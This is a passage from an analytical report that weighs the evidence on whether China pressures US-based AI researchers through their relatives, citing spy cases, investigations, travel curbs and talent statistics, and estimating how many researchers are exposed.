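In 2019 the officer first asked about immigration lawyers and how dissidents obtained asylum, because the ministry wanted to get asylum for people it chose. Tang scanned the business cards of at least ten lawyers. Later he recorded an online Tiananmen commemoration and reported on the speakers at a panel in a Queens restaurant and on the staff and fundraising of a dissident running for Congress. He also started a group chat for about 140 supporters of his movement and added the officer to it under an American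 phone number.

Tang met the ministry's officers in Macau in January 2019 and April 2023 and in mainland China in April 2022, and took lie-detector tests. On the mainland trip, the officers installed software on his phone that sent them every picture he took. They also paid relatives of his in China. Tang himself received about $4,200 a year, according to Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese dissident who admitted spying for Beijing in the US gets no jail time*, an Associated Press report.

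Tang had been helping the ministry for about four years by the time he reached the mainland. His lawyer said that Tang's mother and brother had already died. The lawyer also said that Tang did not know his contact was a spy until he got to China, but according to the FBI, Tang believed this from the start. The meetings in Macau make the lawyer's version hard to accept, at least if "China" means the mainland.

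In June 2023 FBI agents told Tang that his phone probably contained Chinese malware, and he confessed. The phone also held a Chinese copy of the FBI's guide to recognising transnational repression. Prosecutors charged him in August 2024, as DW's *US* (2024) reported. In September 2025 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to act as an unregistered foreign agent, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Queens Man Pleads Guilty To Participating In A Conspiracy*. On 12 November 2026 Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to three years' probation, although the prosecutor had asked for the maximum of five years in prison.

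Four people who believed Tang had harmed them spoke at the sentencing, and several said that relatives in China had died in suspicious circumstances after the speakers' activism became known. Koeltl found that such claims could not be proven. The complaint describes one milder case. The shared email account held screenshots from the group chat of a Queens dissident's criticisms of the party, and in June 2023 officials approached one of the dissident's relatives in China with an order for the dissident to keep quiet. Tang's reports could have prompted this, although the FBI doesn't draw that connection.

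The public record contains no threat against Tang's relatives, and refusing would have left him no worse off, so the ministry induced rather than coerced him. But the Chinese state was also the reason he couldn't go home, so it could easily offer to let him return, which no American employer or agency could have matched.

### Targets and demands

What officials want depends mostly on whom they are dealing with:

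| Target | Usual demand | Pressure or favour |
|---|---|---|
| Dissidents | Silence, sometimes information about other dissidents | Police visits to parents; for Tang, a trip home and payments to relatives |
| Uyghurs | Silence and information about other Uyghurs | Threats to relatives, control of contact, allegedly detention |
| Fugitives | Return to China | Exit bans, arrests of relatives, restrictions on children's schooling |
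| Students | Silence | Warnings to parents, limits on their travel |
| Engineers | Information | Usually money or a job; no clear case of threats to relatives among those described here |

The row for fugitives includes people who are not ordinary criminals. ICIJ examined about 50 cases of people China had pursued through Interpol, the international police organisation, including businesspeople, Uyghur activists and members of the banned Falun Gong movement. In some cases, Chinese authorities had arrested family members to put pressure on the target.

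Threats meant to extract information are documented less often than threats meant to enforce silence. The clearest claim comes from Shadeke Maimaitiazezi, a Uyghur textile trader in Istanbul with three children still in Xinjiang. He told Turkish investigators that an officer from his home town had reminded him of his relatives there and told him to think about their fate. He also said that officers in Hong Kong offered in 2023 to save him if he spied on Uyghurs in Turkey, and threatened to destroy him and everyone he loved if he refused.

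A Turkish court sentenced him to twelve and a half years for spying, and he has appealed, according to ICIJ's report on dissidents who became informants. The indictment alleges that the officers also paid him more than $100,000, so fear may not have been his only motive. He has since denied spying and says the Turkish authorities forced his statement out of him, which also casts doubt on his account of the threats. ICIJ found that 48 of its 105 interviewees believed someone had spied on them, had been asked to spy on others, or knew of people in their community who had been asked. Because the figure combines all three groups, it doesn't show how many were asked themselves.

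Of these cases, Ping Li's is the closest to that of an engineer at a technology company. He worked in telecommunications and IT in Florida, and in November 2024 a court sentenced him to four years in prison for collecting information for the Ministry of State Security. The ministry seeks information about dissidents, among other things, from such contacts. The House committee's summary of his case does not mention his family.

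### Iran and North Korea

Iran also questions and jails the relatives of its critics abroad, especially journalists. American prosecutors alleged in 2021 that Iranian officials had offered relatives of Masih Alinejad, a journalist in New York, money to lure her to a third country where agents could seize her. The relatives refused, though an Iranian court had already sent her brother to prison. In 2025, a New York jury convicted two men of plotting to have her killed. Iran has also pressured at least one scientist for information, although it did so directly rather than through his relatives. Ahmadreza Djalali, a specialist in disaster medicine who lived in Sweden, wrote from prison that Iran had sentenced him to death because he refused to spy for it in Europe.

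North Korea sends labourers and computer programmers abroad to earn foreign currency, and usually keeps their close relatives at home as a guarantee that the workers will return.

China lets its students and scientists leave freely, and most of their families will never hear from the police about them. When the state does take an interest, its particular advantage is that it can give or take away many ordinary things. Millions of emigrants have relatives with a state job, a passport or a child at a good school, and an officer can reach nearly any of these households by telephone. China therefore has less need than Iran to hire gunmen, and it can reach far more people than North Korea can. Threats to families are hard to count, so it is unknown how the three countries compare in numbers.

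### From dissidents to scientists

Almost all the means of pressure used on dissidents can also be used on scientists. An officer could visit Zhao's parents in Hangzhou as easily as he could visit Rowan's father. Zhao is more exposed than Tang was in one respect, because dissidents mostly stay away from China, while a researcher who flies home every Spring Festival can be stopped at the airport by an exit ban.

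Officials would find it harder to check what Zhao gave them. If they demanded a training method, she could leave out a step, and a laboratory in China might use weeks of computing time before anyone suspected her. Tang's polygraphs and the software on his phone show that the ministry will make some effort to check a source. But he mostly reported on meetings he would have attended anyway, and he had no employer watching his devices.

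Threatening a researcher's family could also undermine China's efforts to recruit scientists. The government spends heavily to attract them home, and a researcher whose parents the police have visited is less likely to accept a professorship in their city. The government has no such reason to be careful with Tang or Jiang.

Offering money is a simpler approach, and Western agencies warn about it more specifically. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that Chinese military intelligence was using fake consulting firms on LinkedIn and similar sites. According to ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*, the supposed recruiters offer academics, officials and others hundreds or thousands of dollars for reports, then move the conversation to another platform. Someone who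 answers such an advertisement may not realise for months that Chinese military intelligence is paying them.

American politicians do claim that China uses family pressure to obtain information. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told a hearing on economic espionage in June 2026 that the party exploits family ties in China to make people silence criticism or "pass along information". His opening statement gave no example of a scientist or an engineer. The lack of scientists among the 105 people interviewed for China Targets is weak evidence that scientists are safe, because its reporters were looking for critics of the government.

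People under this kind of pressure also tend to keep quiet about it. Most of ICIJ's interviewees had never reported the threats to the authorities where they lived, because they feared retaliation or doubted that the police could help. Police told some of those who did report threats that there was no evidence of a crime. An engineer has another reason to keep quiet, because her employer might respond by removing her access to the work.

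## Have AI researchers been pressured through their relatives?

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, make the strongest published claim that China uses families to gain access to American AI research. The two brothers work at Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security. They write that the Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of "highest-level national policy" and routinely uses their family and financial ties to the mainland to make them collect commercial and other intelligence. They also write that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab.

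The report describes pressure that escalates. Officials begin by limiting a relative's health care or career. Later they may confiscate property, imprison relatives or make them disappear, and intimidate the person herself in the United States. The report contains little evidence on whether officials have done this to engineers, though it is plausible that they could, since most of it resembles what dissidents and fugitives have described.

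### Who told Gladstone

Harris and Harris spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 specialists. These included former intelligence officers and lab researchers, but also constitutional lawyers, data-centre builders and export control experts, most of whom would know nothing about police visits to a researcher's parents. The brothers attribute the steps of escalation to "intelligence professionals with direct experience" but don't say how many. They attribute the claim that the ministry selects people by ethnicity as well as nationality to "several" former defence and intelligence officers.

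Anonymity is normal on this subject, and people who have worked on such cases may well know things they can't publish. But a reader can't tell whether three officers saw three cases or had all heard about the same one. Selection by ethnicity also doesn't imply threats, since a recruiter might approach ethnic Chinese engineers because he shares a language with them and then offer them money.

The personnel section links to a few public documents. One, the indictment of Google engineer Linwei Ding, describes him looking for investors and alleges no threat to his family. Another, a news article about Xi Jinping's call for ethnic Chinese people to tell Beijing's story, is more about propaganda than espionage.

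The most vivid evidence is a story that a former senior national security official told the brothers about a dormitory in Berkeley. He said a power cut in Oakland had left the dormitory dark and most of the campus offline. The Chinese students panicked, he said, because they had to check in at set times, and if they failed to, "maybe your mom's insulin medicine doesn't show up". The official was not there and heard the story through a counterintelligence office that had talked to a student employee who looked after the dormitory, so it passed through at least two people before the brothers heard it. The insulin was his example of what might happen, and he described no parent who had actually gone without it. He also gave no date and didn't explain why the students couldn't check in using mobile data.

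Even if every detail is right, the story is about students who had to report in. It doesn't include what they studied or whether anyone asked them for research.

In a second anecdote, closer to AI, a former senior intelligence official told the brothers about non-public cases in which unpublished Google research had reached China and become widely available to university students there. He may be right, but the brothers don't say how the research left Google, and a hacker could have taken it or an employee could have sold it.

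The claim about penetration has the same gap. In the personnel section, its source is one former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence. Elsewhere the brothers cite lab employees who said that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, and one who described a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because so much of its work was being spied on. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the company's leaders knew China had probably got in, but he stressed that he was guessing and had no direct knowledge of what they thought. Harris and Harris advise readers to assume that China already has every American lab's algorithmic secrets. This assumption may be prudent for someone designing a secure facility, but it isn't a finding. Hackers could also penetrate every lab without the police contacting any researcher's family.

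The report's redacted parts may contain better evidence. Perrigo writes in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, an article for TIME, that an unredacted version circulated in the White House, according to the brothers. OpenAI told him that the report's claims about weak security at the company appeared outdated, but that response concerned software flaws, so it isn't evidence for or against the claims about families.

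In the published report, Harris and Harris describe no AI researcher, named or anonymous, whom China has pressured through relatives. Their wording is more careful than the report's reputation suggests. On AI researchers in particular, they write of the leverage the party "can exert" over those with family or assets within its reach.

### How the claim grew

A year later two Republican senators, Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley, wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage. They wrote that "an April 2025 report" had noted pressure campaigns against Chinese citizens and ethnic Chinese people abroad "who work on frontier AI" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026).

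Harris and Harris wrote that the party pressures ethnic Chinese people abroad in general, and that it could pressure researchers. The senators wrote that it already pressures people who work on frontier AI, but they added no case to support the change. Their one example of an insider was Ding, and they asked the companies about staff vetting and how many Chinese nationals they employ. A reader of both documents might think that two sources agree, but the senators were only passing on what the brothers had written.

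*A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith's 2026 written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, also uses Ding as its example. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, named insiders as one of three main threats to frontier labs, along with hacking and the copying of models through their outputs. He asked for more attention to privileged access, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity. A researcher blackmailed through her parents would have been a far more alarming example to give Congress. Feith may not have known of one, or may have known of one he couldn't mention in public.

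### The Stanford investigation

Student journalists Garret Molloy and Elsa Johnson interviewed more than a dozen professors, students and China experts over about ten months for *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford*, published in The Stanford Review in May 2025. They concluded that China was running a broad intelligence-gathering campaign at the university, and anonymous faculty members told them that the campaign concentrated on AI and robotics.

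Matthew Turpin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, said that Chinese police had called in parents and relatives "for a talk" to encourage Chinese nationals to hand over information. This is the clearest on-the-record statement that officials have used families to obtain research and not just to silence critics. Turpin was in a position to know, but he gave no name, date or field of research, so it is unclear whether any of these people worked on AI or at Stanford.

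The other interviews mostly describe reporting without threats. One Chinese student said that many of his compatriots had handlers who wanted to know what was going on at Stanford, and called this "a very normal thing". An unnamed expert said that some students hand over as little as they can, others cooperate to keep their scholarships, and a few see an opportunity and collect all they can. Only the first group sounds coerced, and the expert did not say what they were afraid of.

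Outsiders could check the investigation's claims about scholarships most easily, because scholarships leave paperwork. The China Scholarship Council, a government body, funds an estimated 15% of Chinese students at American universities. Molloy and Johnson report that its students must send regular "situation reports" on their research to Chinese diplomats. They also cite Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, which found that students had to sign loyalty pledges and name guarantors, often relatives, who would owe money if the student broke the pledge. This gives officials leverage over doctoral students through their families, but a debt that the guarantor agreed to beforehand is much milder than a threat of prison, and the leverage may have ended by the time a student joins a frontier lab.

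The investigation's named case is weak evidence of pressure through relatives. Prosecutors charged Chen Song, a visiting researcher at Stanford, in 2020 with hiding her ties to the Chinese army to get a visa. They alleged that she had sent a Chinese government body updates on her work. Molloy and Johnson use the case to illustrate how the party demands compliance, but the charges described an army researcher reporting to her own government, with no threat to her relatives. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2021.

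The article opens with a case that doesn't involve AI. A man calling himself Charles Chen had posed as a Stanford student for years and contacted students online, nearly all of them women who studied China. He offered one of them, whom the article calls Anna, a paid trip to Beijing, and mentioned details about her that she had never told him. Experts who helped her thought he probably worked for China's Ministry of State Security.

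Stanford (2025) neither confirmed nor denied the reports. It replied that it was looking into them and had contacted federal law enforcement. It also said it does no classified or secret research, so officials would have less to gain from threatening people there than at a frontier lab.

In March 2026 Johnson told a House committee that suspected Chinese agents had targeted her. According to IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student Claims Chinese Communist Party Spies Targeted Her*, she described intimidating calls and warnings that her family was under surveillance. The FBI had told her privately of its concerns but has not commented publicly on the case. The Daily Signal reports that she thought Stanford had not done enough to protect her. Because her testimony is first-hand, it is better evidence than most of the original article. But according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Spies 'Targeted US College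 Women For Years'*, she described a suspected operative's attempt to recruit her and a years-long effort to cultivate and pressure women students who researched China-related subjects. These students are a different group from the engineers at a frontier lab.

In Catholic University of America's *Authoritarian Abroad Interview with Elsa Johnson Part 4*, Johnson also said that more people came forward after publication, some with experiences "even more shocking". She had not published their accounts by then. If one of them is an AI researcher with messages from an official, that account would be stronger evidence than the rest of the investigation.

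### Controls on AI staff inside China

The Chinese government restricts AI researchers who work in China and has recently begun to restrict their families. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, for fear of leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Some companies have also taken their leading researchers' passports, a practice that The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* traces to DeepSeek.

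By May 2026, the advice had become a requirement for some. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that government agencies were telling people in advanced AI work at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* points out that China had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists, senior researchers at public institutions and heads of state companies, so the change was to include engineers at private companies.

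In September Bloomberg reported that the rule now covered some spouses and children. Close relatives of certain AI and chip executives need permission even for a short trip, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a summary on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The rule doesn't ban travel completely, and Bloomberg could not establish how many families it affects. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) adds that the government plans to lengthen the list over time.

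Chinese officials had become more worried after Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, for $2 billion. The government later forced Meta to undo the purchase and reportedly barred the founders from leaving China.

Most of this comes from one news agency's anonymous sources, even though many websites have repeated it. The new exit rules, however, are public. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued them in July 2026. Since 15 September, officials have been able to stop citizens from leaving the country for breaking technology export rules in a way that could harm China's industrial or technological security. Officials could already stop anyone who might endanger national security, so the change may be small in practice. Pandey (2026), in *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans*, notes analysts' concern about the rules' broad wording.

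The rules could affect some researchers in America. Suppose a colleague of Mei Zhao's has a Chinese passport and worked at an AI company in Beijing before moving to San Francisco. If she flies home for a holiday, an official could accuse her of having taken controlled technology with her when she moved, and stop her from leaving. RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล* cites a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo that the rules are aimed partly at Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies. This may mean those companies' offices in China, and nobody yet knows how officials will enforce the rules. According to the lawyer Zhou's *China's new exit and entry regulation* (2026), foreigners can instead be refused entry for one to five years for offences such as giving false information on a visa application. A researcher who has become an American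 citizen could therefore be unable to visit her parents in China for years.

These controls are good evidence that the Chinese government is willing to involve families. It regards AI engineers as strategic assets, and if Bloomberg's sources are right, it will restrict a wife or child because of a family member's job in AI. It is now harder to argue than it was before 2026 that China would never risk offending such sought-after people by involving their families.

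But the controls aim to keep knowledge in China, which is much easier than getting it out of California. An official who wants an executive to come back from a conference only has to refuse his wife a travel permit. The people on the list also work in China, where the state can deal with them through their employers. Zhao works in San Francisco, so officials can reach her only through her parents or when she visits. The controls therefore make it more likely that China would try to pressure someone like her, but they are not an example of such pressure.

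### Weighing the silence

The Gladstone report, the senators' letter and the Stanford investigation do not identify any AI researcher whom China pressured through relatives for information. People who think the practice is common say that those involved have reasons to keep it secret. A victim who speaks out puts her parents in more danger, may lose her job and, if she has already handed something over, would be confessing to a crime. The FBI may want to keep a case secret so that it can watch the officer who made the threat, and a lab does not want to tell its investors. Stanford insiders told Molloy and Johnson that the authorities usually cancel a student's visa quietly instead of announcing a case.

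All of that is plausible, but the public would see the same silence if officials had threatened only two AI researchers' families, or none. Anyone who counts the silence as a sign of successful intimidation would have to say what they would expect to see if there had been no intimidation.

Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose that each case has a fixed, independent chance of becoming public. The table gives the probability that no case at all has come out, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

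| Chance that a case becomes public | If there were 5 cases | If there were 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 77% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 200 | 98% | 61% |

In the first row, complete silence would be about 130 times as likely with 5 cases as with 100, so it would be strong evidence that such cases are rare. In the second row, it would be only 1.6 times as likely, so it would be weak evidence. People who disagree about how to interpret the silence therefore mostly disagree about how often such cases become public.

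The chance that such pressure becomes public probably depends on how the researcher responded. If she refused and told nobody, there may be no trace outside her family, and even 1 in 200 could be too high an estimate. If she copied files and her employer caught her, there would be a criminal case, and her lawyer would have a strong reason to mention the threat because it could shorten her sentence. Yuanjun Tang's lawyer talked about his client's family in court. In the thefts by Linwei Ding, Xiaorong You, Chenguang Gong and Hongjin Tan, the known motives were money, jobs and shares in a company. Some defendants might still keep quiet to protect their parents, but it would be surprising if all of them did.

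So the lack of reported cases is some evidence that few files have been stolen under coercion, but very weak evidence that few researchers have been threatened. It is also weak evidence that few have been coerced into sharing secrets in conversation. Google found Ding's uploads in its logs, but a researcher who explained an algorithmic secret to a cousin over dinner would leave no such record.

The most convincing evidence would be a court case that included the officer's own messages, like the recordings and chat logs that ICIJ collected from dissidents. A leaked instruction from the ministry to its provincial offices would also help, especially if it named AI companies. Either would prove that the practice exists, though one case would be little evidence of how common it is.

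Finding out how often this happens would require a count. The FBI could publish how many AI workers reported an approach in a given year, and how many of those approaches came through relatives, without identifying anyone. NIH has published similar totals for undisclosed affiliations. A low figure could mean either that approaches are rare or that people are afraid to report them, and making reporting safer would help show which. If a lab promised that nobody would lose access to their work for reporting a threat, and twenty reports arrived within a year, then people had been staying silent out of fear. If hardly any arrived, even though staff used the same channel for other problems, the better explanation would be that such threats are rare.

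Researchers could also survey AI workers directly with a list experiment, which keeps each person's answer to the sensitive question hidden. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, such as "an official has asked my relatives about my work". The difference between the two averages is an estimate of the share of people the fifth statement applies to. This estimate is imprecise. With 1,000 people in each half and a standard deviation of about one in their answers, the standard error would be roughly 4.5 percentage points. A survey of that size could detect pressure on one AI worker in five, but it couldn't distinguish one in fifty from none.

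## How many AI researchers in the United States could be reached this way?

Nobody has published a survey of AI workers' relatives, so the number of workers with close family in China is unknown. Several groups have counted how many leading researchers studied in China, and any estimate has to start from those counts.

### How the studies count

The main figures all use the method of the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, published in 2020. The institute took researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference and counted the country of each one's first degree as their country of origin. For the 2019 conference, it drew 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers at random and traced their 675 authors through LinkedIn and personal websites (Sheehan and Zhuang, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, 2025).

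Classifying researchers by the country of their first degree can misstate where they come from. Kaiming He, whose work on very deep neural networks underlies most generative AI, went to Tsinghua University and counts as Chinese. Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan but would count as American because she took her first degree at Princeton.

The result also depends on how selective the sample is. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's research arm, found in its first count, which covered the 2018 conference, that Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of the most elite work but about 25% of the work in a wider tier (MacroPolo 2019). A frontier lab that hired only from the most elite tier in 2018 might have had far fewer Chinese-born staff than the usual figures suggest.

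### The share has grown to about a third

MacroPolo closed in 2025, but two successors repeated its count for that year's conference. The larger count, published by the Carnegie Endowment's China centre in September 2026, covers the 10,280 of 25,677 authors whose full careers it could trace. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the data came from histories that authors enter themselves on the conference's submission site, and that AI tools processed these histories and people checked the results. The other count, by The Economist, used a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors.

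| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025, Carnegie | 2025, The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China, all authors | 29% | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27.1% | 40.6% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46.4% | 34.2% | 32% |
| First degree from China, among those working in the United States | 27% | 32% or 38% | 36% | 35% |

The last row, the share of US-based authors with a Chinese first degree, matters most here. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* reports that this share rose by four percentage points after 2022, but its summary doesn't give the level. The level can be calculated from counts in a Korean news report, 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026). Of 5,903 authors with a Chinese first degree, 21.2%, or about 1,250, worked in the United States. They made up 36% of the 3,514 authors working there, slightly more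 than the roughly 1,210 with an American first degree.

The Economist's random sample gave almost the same figure, which suggests that Carnegie's result wasn't greatly distorted by leaving out the 60% of authors Carnegie couldn't trace. If those authors were very different from the rest, the two figures should have differed.

For 2022, the same calculation gives 32%, but Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites the Paulson Institute for 38%, probably because the two figures use different rules about whom to include. With 38% as the baseline, the share has fallen slightly since 2022 instead of rising. The 2019 figure comes from only about 400 people at American institutions and could easily be off by four or five points. The long-term rise from about a quarter to about a third looks real, but the share could have risen or fallen since 2022.

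Chinese-origin researchers make up a larger share of the American workforce than before, even though more of them stay in China. In 2025, 21% of them worked in the United States, down from 32% three years earlier. But China now produces so many of the conference's authors that this smaller fraction still makes up much of the American total. Chinese-origin authors working in the United States fell from about 15% to 12% of all authors worldwide.

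Carnegie's publication also confirms that its ratio of thirty to one compares Chinese-origin researchers in the United States with American-origin researchers in China.

### Most of those who came have stayed

Sheehan and Zhuang looked again at the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who had studied or worked at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions elsewhere.

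Because the study covered only 100 people, the true share could plausibly be from about 79% to 92%. The study also defines an American institution by its headquarters, so someone at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing could be among the 87. Neither problem changes the main finding much, since even 79% is a high share to keep over six years of worsening relations between the two countries.

Many of the 87 had left universities for industry, and 41 now work for American companies, more than half of them at seven large technology firms including Google, Meta and Nvidia. Forty are professors, and six are doctoral students or postdocs. The move to industry matters more for security than the retention rate does, because an engineer at a company like Google DeepMind may know things it keeps secret, while professors intend to publish most of what they know.

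Family leverage over researchers who stay in the United States for years can weaken or persist. Researchers who become citizens can sponsor their parents for permanent residence, which green card holders cannot do, and some parents will die or move. Other parents will grow old in China and depend on a hospital or pension office that officials can influence. The follow-up recorded jobs but not families, so it can't show which is more common.

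### Who works at the frontier labs

Mei Zhao would appear in these studies only if her lab let her publish, and many labs now publish little of their best work. Google, Microsoft and Meta were all among the ten most common workplaces of NeurIPS authors in 2022, but by 2025 Google was the only one of the three still on the list, in seventh place, according to 헤럴드경제. The growth of Chinese and Korean universities explains part of this change, and secrecy probably explains some of the rest.

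The Economist also cautions that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, and that Chinese companies that release their models openly have less reason to keep their methods secret. Both should inflate the share of authors who work in China. They have less effect on the figures for America, where the larger problem is that the sample consists of people who publish. It includes many doctoral students, who have no access to a company's secrets, and misses many engineers who do, probably including employees like Linwei Ding.

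Direct evidence about lab staff is patchy, and the few available figures range from 15% to 64%:

| Group | Chinese connection | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| First 11 hires named for Meta's superintelligence lab, June 2025 | 7 born in China (64%) | Company memo seen by The New York Times |
| 44 people said to work in that lab | Half reportedly from China | List posted online, attributed to an anonymous employee |
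| 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 | 15% with at least one degree from a Chinese institution | The Economist's analysis |

The memo is the best evidence of how many Meta researchers are immigrants. Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, report that all eleven people named in the memo were immigrants. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had picked those eleven as stars for a new laboratory, so they can't represent the company's whole research staff.

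The list of 44 is much weaker evidence than the attention it has received suggests. NDTV's *List of 44 People in Meta's Superintelligence Team Revealed* traces it to a social media user who said it came from an anonymous employee. The Economist and the Chinese site 凤凰网, in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), both cite a leaked list, presumably the same one, on which half the staff were from China. "From China" could refer to birth, citizenship or a degree. 凤凰网 also mentions social media users who watched an OpenAI launch and judged that at least half of the young Asian researchers around its chief executive were ethnically Chinese, but such impressions are not a reliable count.

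OpenAI's 15% comes from a larger and better-documented group, but it includes marketing, design and leadership staff. If a third of the 483 contributors had such jobs and none of that third had a Chinese degree, the share among technical staff would be about 22%. But The Economist counted any Chinese degree, not just a first one, which raises the figure. The difference between Meta and OpenAI may be partly real, since companies recruit through their staff's contacts, but the lists are too different to show that.

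The companies could replace these estimates with actual numbers. In April 2026, Senators Banks and Grassley wrote to nine of them to ask how many Chinese nationals each employed and how many of those had direct or indirect privileged access, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). Answers were due on 20 May. No company appears to have published its answer, and the senators have not published a total.

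A partial count exists for government laboratories. According to a letter from senators quoted in The Washington Times (2026), as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals had received approval for access to the US national laboratories in recent years. The figure excludes permanent residents, who the senators thought might add hundreds or thousands more. It also does not cover AI companies, where no agency has to approve each foreign employee in the same way.

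Even complete answers from the companies would describe citizenship, which is a poor guide to where someone's relatives live.

### From Chinese-origin to exposed

A researcher is exposed to this kind of pressure only if Chinese officials can reach their close relatives and the researcher knows or has access to something worth taking. One way to estimate how many researchers are exposed is to start with the conference authors and remove those who don't meet both conditions.

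Carnegie traced about 40% of the authors. If the rest resemble them, about 3,100 people with a Chinese first degree and a paper at NeurIPS 2025 were working in the United States. The later steps are much less certain:

| Condition | Share who meet it | Basis | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese first degree, working in the United States | – | Carnegie's counts, scaled up | 3,100 |
| Close relatives in China | 80–95% | Guess | 2,500–2,900 |
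| Job at a company | 47% | 41 of the 87 people in the follow-up | 1,200–1,400 |
| Access to a frontier lab's secrets | 20–50% | Guess | 230–700 |

The guess about relatives is high because most people who went to university in China grew up there, and many of these researchers are young enough to have living parents. The 47% is based on data about people who were already publishing in 2019 and have had six years to find jobs. The 2025 authors include more recent students, so a smaller share of them probably work for companies now, though some students will join labs later. Company researchers may also differ in what they can access. One at Amazon may work on product recommendations, and one at Tesla on cars. Nobody outside the companies knows how many could open the files or describe the methods that a rival state would most want.

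This calculation misses everyone who doesn't publish, so a second one starts from the labs. If 15–50% of employees with access to important secrets studied in China, as the OpenAI and Meta figures suggest, and 80–95% of those have close relatives there, then 120 to 475 of every 1,000 such employees are exposed. If American frontier labs have 5,000 employees with this access, a number chosen only for illustration, the total is about 600 to 2,400. With 2,000 employees, it would be 240 to 950.

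Together, the two calculations suggest a range of a few hundred to a couple of thousand people. This is a rough estimate, and a better figure for access could change it substantially. Limiting the count to people with relatives in China matters much less, because it removes at most one person in five. Nearly all Chinese-origin staff at a lab probably have family in China, so having family there does little to distinguish one from another.

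Both calculations leave out people with relatives in China but no Chinese degree, such as those who moved to America as children or married into a Chinese family.

An exposed person is only someone officials could try to pressure. Matt Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that "we cannot know" what percentage of people are doing economic espionage. The number of exposed people can't be used to estimate that percentage, because it would be the same whether officials had contacted half of their families or none. Estimating how likely an exposed person is to be approached also requires different evidence.

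### Researchers from other countries

Governments other than China's also put pressure on relatives. About 30% of the traced authors working in the United States, roughly 1,050 people, had first degrees from neither China nor the United States. Scaled up in the same way, that would be about 2,600 people. The foreign share is even larger among new graduates. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that people without American citizenship earned nearly half of AI-related doctorates in the United States.

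Many of these researchers come from India or Europe, which each accounted for 11% of researchers at American institutions in the 2019 sample. The headline figures do not list Iran, Egypt or Turkey separately, though their governments have put pressure on relatives of people abroad. In Carnegie's 2025 data, about 87% of all authors came from China, the United States, Europe, India and South Korea. All other countries, including Canada and Japan, share the remaining 13%, so there must be far fewer Iranian researchers than Chinese ones in America.

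Even a small group can include people who are very exposed. An Iranian engineer at a frontier lab may have parents in Tehran and know as much about training models as Zhao does. Iran has less use than China for a method that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, but a copy of a finished model would be useful to Iran because it could never afford to train one.

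## How likely is any one researcher to be recruited or coerced?

A few hundred to a couple of thousand people at American frontier labs probably have close relatives in China and know something a rival state would want. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many of them Chinese officials will approach, or how many would agree to help. The closest available figures are counts of people American authorities have caught spying, mostly in other industries.

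### What the counts of spies measure

Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, made the most useful count. He directs immigration studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He listed 1,485 people whom the authorities had identified as spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019, and compared each group's spies with its population:

| Born in | Identified spies | Chance per person per year | Without arms-export cases |
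|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 583 | 1 in 13.1 million | 1 in 25.8 million |
| All other countries | 890 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 5.3 million |
| China | 184 | 1 in 404,000 | 1 in 614,000 |
| Iran | 84 | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 168,000 |

Nowrasteh defined spies very broadly, including whistleblowers, fugitives and people still awaiting trial. More than half of the 1,485 people he counted had broken arms-export law, and 281 of those had supplied people in Mexico, probably drug cartels and other criminals, so the last column leaves out the arms cases. He did not count hackers who worked from abroad or people who faced only lawsuits from companies.

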